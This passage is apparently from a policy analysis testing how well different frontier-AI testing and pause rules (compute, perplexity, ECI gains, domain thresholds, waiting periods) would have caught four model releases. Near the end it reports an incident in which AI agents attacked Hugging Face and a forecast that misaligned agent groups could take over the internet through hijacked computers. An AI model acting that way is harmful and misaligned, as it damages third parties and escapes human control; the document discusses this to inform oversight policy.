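The table shows whether each rule would have called for a test or a pause before the new model had its full abilities, afterwards, or not at all. It includes two versions of a general limit, one based on perplexity and the other on a gain of 5 ECI points.

| Rule | o1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute | unknown; not at all if only pretraining counts | unknown; probably not at all if only pretraining counts | unknown, possibly before | unknown, possibly before |
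| Perplexity limit | not at all | probably not at all; score unpublished | unknown; no common scale | probably before, with a limit at 0.80 |
| ECI gain of 5 points | after | probably not at all | after, but borderline | after, if the unconfirmed score is right |
| Domain thresholds | not at all for mathematics | tested after, but below High | after | after |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | after | probably not at all | after | after |

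The compute row is uncertain because the developers have not published the training compute for these four models. If Mythos Preview was a larger model, as its price suggests, it might have passed the fourfold threshold partway through training. The calendar part of Anthropic's old policy is easier to check. Mythos Preview and Astra each came about two months after their predecessors, so testing every three months could have missed both, and testing every six months could have missed all four models.

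The perplexity limit works best for Astra. Sol scored about 0.82, so a limit of 0.80 would probably have forced OpenAI to stop during Astra's pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that makes a model an effective hacker. But choosing 0.80 requires hindsight. For o1, no choice of limit would have worked, because o1 scored the same as GPT-4o.

A limit on ECI gains would have caught o1 easily, but only after training. With a 5-point limit, the result for Mythos Preview would depend on the estimate used, since its gain was about 5 points on Epoch's scale and 8 on Anthropic's. The uncertainty in a single ECI score is often about as large as that limit.

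Domain thresholds gave OpenAI a reason to act on Astra before release, but only after internal use had begun. Anthropic's staff had also used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. Amodei's proposed law would cover this period of internal use by requiring a risk assessment when it begins.

A waiting period would probably have had little effect on o1, since the models of 2024 could do little AI research on their own. It would have mattered more for Mythos Preview. If the wait had started when staff began using the model on February 24, a 60-day wait would have ended on April 25 and a 90-day wait on May 25. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, so it would have had at most 45 days before release to use Mythos Preview to improve that model's capabilities, or 15 days with the 90-day wait. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, it would have had 91 days.

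For Astra, a wait starting with OpenAI's August 7 notice would have lasted until October 6 or November 5. Either way, it would have covered the whole time from the start of the Navier–Stokes model's training to its proof. OpenAI has not published how much Astra helped, but Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

No single rule would have taken effect before all four jumps. Perplexity is useful as an early trigger when pretraining improves, but catching gains from reinforcement learning requires testing the finished model. The Codex-Max result is a reason to have outsiders repeat those tests, since a strict rule based only on OpenAI's capture-the-flag score might have stopped a model that Irregular found no better than GPT-5.

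### Hidden steps and irreversible mistakes

The argument for strict limits is that an average understates the step in some field, and that this step is so large that society could not recover from a mistake with the new model. The cases bear mainly on the first claim. Mythos Preview is good evidence for it in exploiting software flaws, while Codex-Max is weak evidence.

None of the four models has caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about the second claim. If each such release had the same independent chance of catastrophe, four releases without one would rule out only a chance above about 53% per release, at 95% confidence. The developers also restricted access to Mythos Preview and Astra, which may partly explain the absence of serious harm.

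Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supports the second claim with the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did minimal economic damage, but he argues that an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

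This forecast is about both ability and behaviour, but the measured jumps are evidence only about ability. The damage would also depend on how quickly defenders noticed the attack and whether they could stop it. Even Astra's perfect record on the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges doesn't show either, because the ranges had no active defenders.
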